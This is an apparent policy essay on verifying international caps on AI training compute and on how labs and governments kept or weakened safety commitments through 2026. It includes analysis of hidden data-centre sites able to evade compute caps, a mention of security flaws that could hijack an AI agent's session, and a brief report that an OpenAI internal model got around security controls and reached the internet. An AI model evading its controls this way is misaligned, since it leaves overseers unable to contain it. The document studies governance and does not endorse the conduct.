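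Records of chip sales can show rivals who owns most frontier AI chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or what it is being used for.

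Whether a hidden site matters depends on the cap on training compute. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations per training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, the times needed to reach these caps are roughly as follows.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | How visible it is | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
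|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites mostly find it, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

To break the highest cap within a year, a state would need a site that is difficult to hide. But it could break the lowest cap in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest cap, recognise this problem and would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities.

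Other proposals rely on hardware to supply the evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on the subject, describe a small extra processor that would produce verifiable claims about what an AI chip had done. Rival states would have to trust its design, oversee its production and keep a register of chips. If inspectors took apart one finished device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust by recording evidence on the line connecting a data centre to the outside world.

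### Whether states could verify a limit on AI

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues make the leading technical case that rivals could see each other's AI work. They consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and look for methods that would protect secrets and still work against a state determined to cheat. They argue that for most rules, the main problem is establishing which models, data and code a project used. Once that was established, inspectors could run whatever tests the agreement required. If this worked, evidence from hardware could reveal that a project had skipped a safety test, which satellites can't do.

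Koopmanschap and Barten favour controlling hardware, but they give the strongest technical reason for doubt. They think states could monitor known facilities and track new chips, but couldn't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. As better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, any cap on computing power must fall, which makes monitoring harder. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

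Daley (2026) makes the broader sceptical argument in *Proving the Negative*. To confirm that a training run stayed below a cap, inspectors might need to see how a state connects and uses its chips, which could reveal details of its military projects and industrial methods. Better analysis would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data. A state that feared this would release less data, its rival would become less certain of its compliance, and opponents of the agreement would demand more access. Daley also argues that discovering a run provides "information, not a warning" if somebody has already trained and copied the model.

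Baker and colleagues set out to protect secrets, so they do consider Daley's objection, but he is right that nobody has shown such protection working across a whole agreement against a hostile state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary site inspections as usable now, and cites research that found that the highest levels of assurance were not yet feasible. On this evidence, states could probably verify a high cap on very large training runs if they accepted inspectors. It is much more doubtful that they could verify a low cap or a ban on certain research. For research bans, Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

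NIPP, an American think tank, objects that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Even if that is true, it counts against an agreement only to the extent that the cheating would go unseen or unpunished.

Inspectors, monitored facilities and jointly approved processors all require the other side's consent, so a state could lose them when an agreement lapsed. Satellites and intelligence agencies would keep working. The United States and China would still know roughly how many large data centres the other had, but far less about what was running in them. Similarly, the United States can still count Russian missiles but not the warheads on them.

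## What AI labs and governments did when commitments weakened

No binding AI treaty has lapsed, because none has come into force. So far, labs and governments have weakened only voluntary commitments. They loosened some, reworded others, and kept others after the government that sponsored them lost power. Breaking these commitments had never carried much of a penalty, so these cases can show what labs and governments do under little pressure, but not what they would do after losing a testing body with real powers.

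### Government testing after January 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. The promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and protecting their model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. All of them said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

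In January 2025, President Trump revoked an executive order issued three months after the first promises. The order had required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. Revoking it ended that requirement but did not affect the promises, which had never depended on the order. However, the administration that had sponsored the promises was gone, and the new one had no political reason to ask about them.

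Two months later Anthropic removed its list of the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change, and TechCrunch reported it. Anthropic then said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how it met them. A cut in the testing itself would have been much harder for outsiders to detect than a change to a public web page.

The testing seems to have continued. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes pre-release tests by the American and British institutes. That summer American government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined, could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them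 within one business day. The government learned what the models could do and the companies got expert security help, so both had good reasons to continue without an order.

The American institute's purpose changed more than its methods did. In March 2025 its parent agency removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside research partners, according to Wired. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that was later changed again. The department told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By September the center had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

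Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Its budget may limit the institute's work more than the new name does. Chatham House notes that in 2023 Britain committed £100 million to the institute over two years, less than the major labs spend in a week.

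The same month, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. A British spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Both governments stayed in the network of national institutes, and the Paris statement contained no testing duties, although the refusal looked like a break with the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, where both had signed.

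| What weakened | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, revoked January 2025 | Duty to report large training runs and test results | Voluntary tests before release |
| UK institute, renamed February 2025 | Any role in bias and free speech | Tests before release, research on safeguards |
| Paris statement, refused February 2025 | A common position with other governments | Membership of the network of institutes |
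| US institute, renamed June 2025 | Emphasis on fairness and "AI safety" | Tests for cyber and biological risks |

Both governments dropped the work that had political opponents and kept the work they used to learn about weapons and hacking. This supports the interest-based view, but it isn't a clean test, because the institutes and their agreements with the labs survived the order's revocation. The practice then lasted long enough for the Trump administration to take it up in its voluntary review scheme of June 2026.

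### How well companies kept the 2023 and Seoul promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the eight promises, using only what each had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

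The figures measure how much an outsider could confirm. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the 11 companies with that score did not necessarily leave their weights unguarded. But for a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise, what it can confirm about other companies' security may matter as much as the security itself.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four others, promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit that would state what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

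Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed those 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best features of every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Most signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework, which anyone could check, but had done far less to fulfil their promises about its contents.

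Labs sometimes fell short even on commitments that outsiders could check. xAI issued a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for the final version and published it in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. Nobody had the power to penalise it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

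In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, OpenAI was disputing how the norm applied, not whether it was valid. Leading labs continued to publish reports on most of their major models after Google's late report. The norm has been fairly robust, perhaps because publishing a report is much less of a burden than delaying a release.

Later safety frameworks are weaker evidence about voluntary promises because, since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law lets each company decide much of what its framework says, so it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

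### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than its rivals in September 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now said it would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its planned safety work.

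Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were pressing ahead. In assurance-game terms, Anthropic had stopped believing that enough others would cooperate.

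The pledge was supposed to matter most when rivals were close behind, since that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. A promise to delay only with a comfortable lead applies when delaying would do the company little competitive harm. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that alerted people to it. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which contains no exception for a company with fast competitors.

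Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their restraint conditional before Anthropic did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said in its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing. By early 2026, all three labs had in effect described themselves as conditional cooperators. Such a group can keep up an existing practice, but it will struggle to start a new one if each lab waits for the others.

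### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

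On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each leading lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

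*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. However, they endorsed different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab following Musk's version could keep training more powerful models and using them internally at full speed.

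The promises led to action on the first step, which a lab can take without anyone else's consent. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that placed outside evaluators inside their companies. The second step has produced much less that outsiders can check. Kitson reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the safety work between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to airlines' cooperation on safety. But airlines share detailed accident findings under regulators' oversight, and the three labs have said little publicly about what they share.

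On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

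Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei (2026) also sets out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If a lab finished one such model a quarter, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of that research for about 15 per cent of the time, while a 60- to 90-day wait would keep it out for between two-thirds and nearly all of the time. Anthropic has therefore adopted a fairly weak version of the rule it recommends, although older models would remain available for research under either version.

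### What restraint cost each lab

| Lab | Costly steps in 2026 | Reasons for caution in reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training by at least six weeks; moved staff to safety work; 14-day wait | Smaller-scale research continues; the company may have had a lead to spare |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most powerful models in September; halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra; put off its stock market listing | The pause followed a failure of its own safeguards |
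| Google DeepMind | None announced with the September endorsements | It may have slowed work without saying so |
| SpaceXAI | None announced with the September endorsements | Musk said research was unlikely to slow |

The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI are not directly comparable. OpenAI stopped training after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, so the company may have been unable to continue safely, or at least to defend continuing. Anthropic's delay was more clearly a choice, if Amodei's account is accurate.

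Critics doubt that the choice was selfless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown for everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead, but a delay by Anthropic alone shrinks it. Karpf's argument therefore explains the proposal for a common limit better than it explains the delay.

Anthropic was also in a better financial position to wait by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's announcement, and was worth about $1.3 trillion once the price settled. It also quotes him as saying that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays", and notes that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in the preceding months.

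The delay also fits February's weaker policy, which allowed for one when the company was ahead. The company may have paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so because conditions had become more favourable, not because it had changed its mind about safety. Neither the written pledge nor its removal therefore seems to be a good guide to how the company will act.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. He also objects that Anthropic encourages everyone else to race by racing to show what responsible development looks like.

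### Shared identity, fear or expected regulation

The July statement is the best evidence of a shared identity. Its signatories worked for competitors and publicly took the same side on a question that affected their employers' profits. Amodei describes another way the profession connects the companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works as long as rival managers want the same recruits, even if they don't care about Anthropic.

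But the signatories said competitive pressure kept labs from slowing down alone. Employees could jointly ask for a slowdown, but only executives could order one. Atomic scientists faced the same obstacle after 1945, although AI researchers have more bargaining power because they can take their skills to a competitor.

Fear explains the timing better. By mid-September the three labs had been working together for only several weeks, so they probably started after the July attack on Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists that attack and the growing use of AI to develop AI as Amodei's two main reasons for acting. A high enough chance of disaster turns the earlier prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so an executive who becomes more frightened could start cooperating without caring any more about rivals.

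Fear can't explain all of the cooperation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's released models a year earlier. But those tests didn't require either lab to delay a release, and more demanding steps came only after the incidents.

The prospect of regulation was a weak motive in September, because President Trump had dismissed the warnings and Kitson thought Congress was unlikely to act before the end of the year. It was a stronger motive by the end of November. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. If the law is about to require some kind of wait, a company that already waits 14 days has an advantage, and its practice may influence the law. The prospect of regulation could therefore have contributed to Anthropic's second announcement, but it doesn't easily explain the first.

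### What antitrust law allows

Labs that want to slow down together face an antitrust problem that a government body can solve for them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually skip this step and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. A joint promise to delay new models could look like a restriction of output.

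*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies the law to four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In each, a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs stop work on similar models.

| Kind of pause | Why a lab pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
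| Agreement | It has a contract with the other labs | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that all the labs use, which tells it when another lab's model fails | Uncertain; lower if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no discretion |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders it to | None for obeying the order |

Suppose that a law required the four labs in the earlier example to follow their joint body's decisions. They are in the last row until the mandate ends on 31 December. From 1 January, each lab can lawfully continue alone, but promising one another to continue may be unlawful. The labs therefore lose their legal protection when they most need to reassure each other. Conditional cooperators keep a norm alive by telling each other, "We will hold back our model if you hold back yours," but a plaintiff could use an email saying this as evidence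 against them.

Antitrust law also makes it harder to punish a lab that stops testing. If the three remaining labs agreed to withhold warnings about attacks from that lab, a court could see them as competitors acting together to exclude a rival. Each lab could withhold warnings on its own, but each would then be tempted to leave the punishment to the others.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint also cites the employees' July statement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down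 on its own.

Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between competitors as an agreement, so the suit may well fail. It could still make executives more careful about what they say. If they stop disclosing their intentions, each lab will find it harder to know whether the others are still cooperating.

American officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also opposed letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under the protection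 of a waiver.

Other lawyers and officials think antitrust law already lets the labs cooperate enough on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs can already work together on safety in several ways. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks.

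The two sides are partly discussing different activities. The sceptics are right that labs don't need an antitrust exemption to warn each other about attacks, and probably don't need one to compare test methods. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Another law protects some joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment, but Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that it excludes agreements that restrict output. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. New guidelines would help, though they wouldn't stop private customers or state governments from suing.

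Congress could go further by protecting pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review, as Felstead suggests. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect less. Kitson describes it as a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, which labs already have the strongest reasons to share.

Antitrust law therefore makes the record look more like what the institutional and interest-based views predict. After an agreement lapses, labs can continue to share warnings but may have to stop promising each other delays. An observer might attribute the end of those promises to selfishness, even if the labs had stopped on legal advice.

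### How the four views fare

The institutional view correctly predicts weak compliance where nobody checked. Companies published frameworks, which outsiders could see, but did much less about what was in them. Nobody enforced the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company couldn't control, and the leading labs wrote exceptions into their own policies. The view explains Anthropic's delay in November less well, because no rule required it and no monitoring body had requested it. The continued government tests are consistent with the view, because the institutes that ran them stayed open.

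Those who emphasise shared identity can cite the July statement and recruits whose preferences affect several companies at once. But if they are right, close professional ties should have produced restraint before the summer of 2026, since the labs had already employed many of the same people for years. Before then, those ties mostly produced joint research and cooperation that required little sacrifice. Shared identity may have influenced how the labs responded to the incidents, for example by making their staff more willing to trust one another.

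Norms explain well why safety reports have survived, and why Anthropic restored its public support for the 2023 commitments after outsiders noticed a missing page. Labs have also copied one another's practices. InfoQ notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with starting, in the summer of 2026, to assess the risks of internal training and use, and he now wants the law to require such assessments. But a slower pace isn't yet a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Executives at four labs approved of it in September, but only two of those labs are known to have accepted substantial delays. If labs behave like the people in her experiment with Xiao, the other two labs' actions will influence the industry more than the executives' statements.

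The interest-based view best explains which commitments survived. Governments kept the tests that served national security, and companies kept the promises that required little sacrifice. The view also explains why Anthropic abandoned its pledge when the company feared falling behind. But it can explain the November delay too easily. The delay could be seen as a way to protect a lead, please future regulators or reassure investors, yet nobody had used those interests to predict it.

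January will be a fairer test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. If Google and SpaceXAI have not slowed by then, a company guided only by its competitive position should start training as soon as it can defend doing so. A realist would find it harder to dismiss a second delay if rivals were catching up and no new incident explained it.
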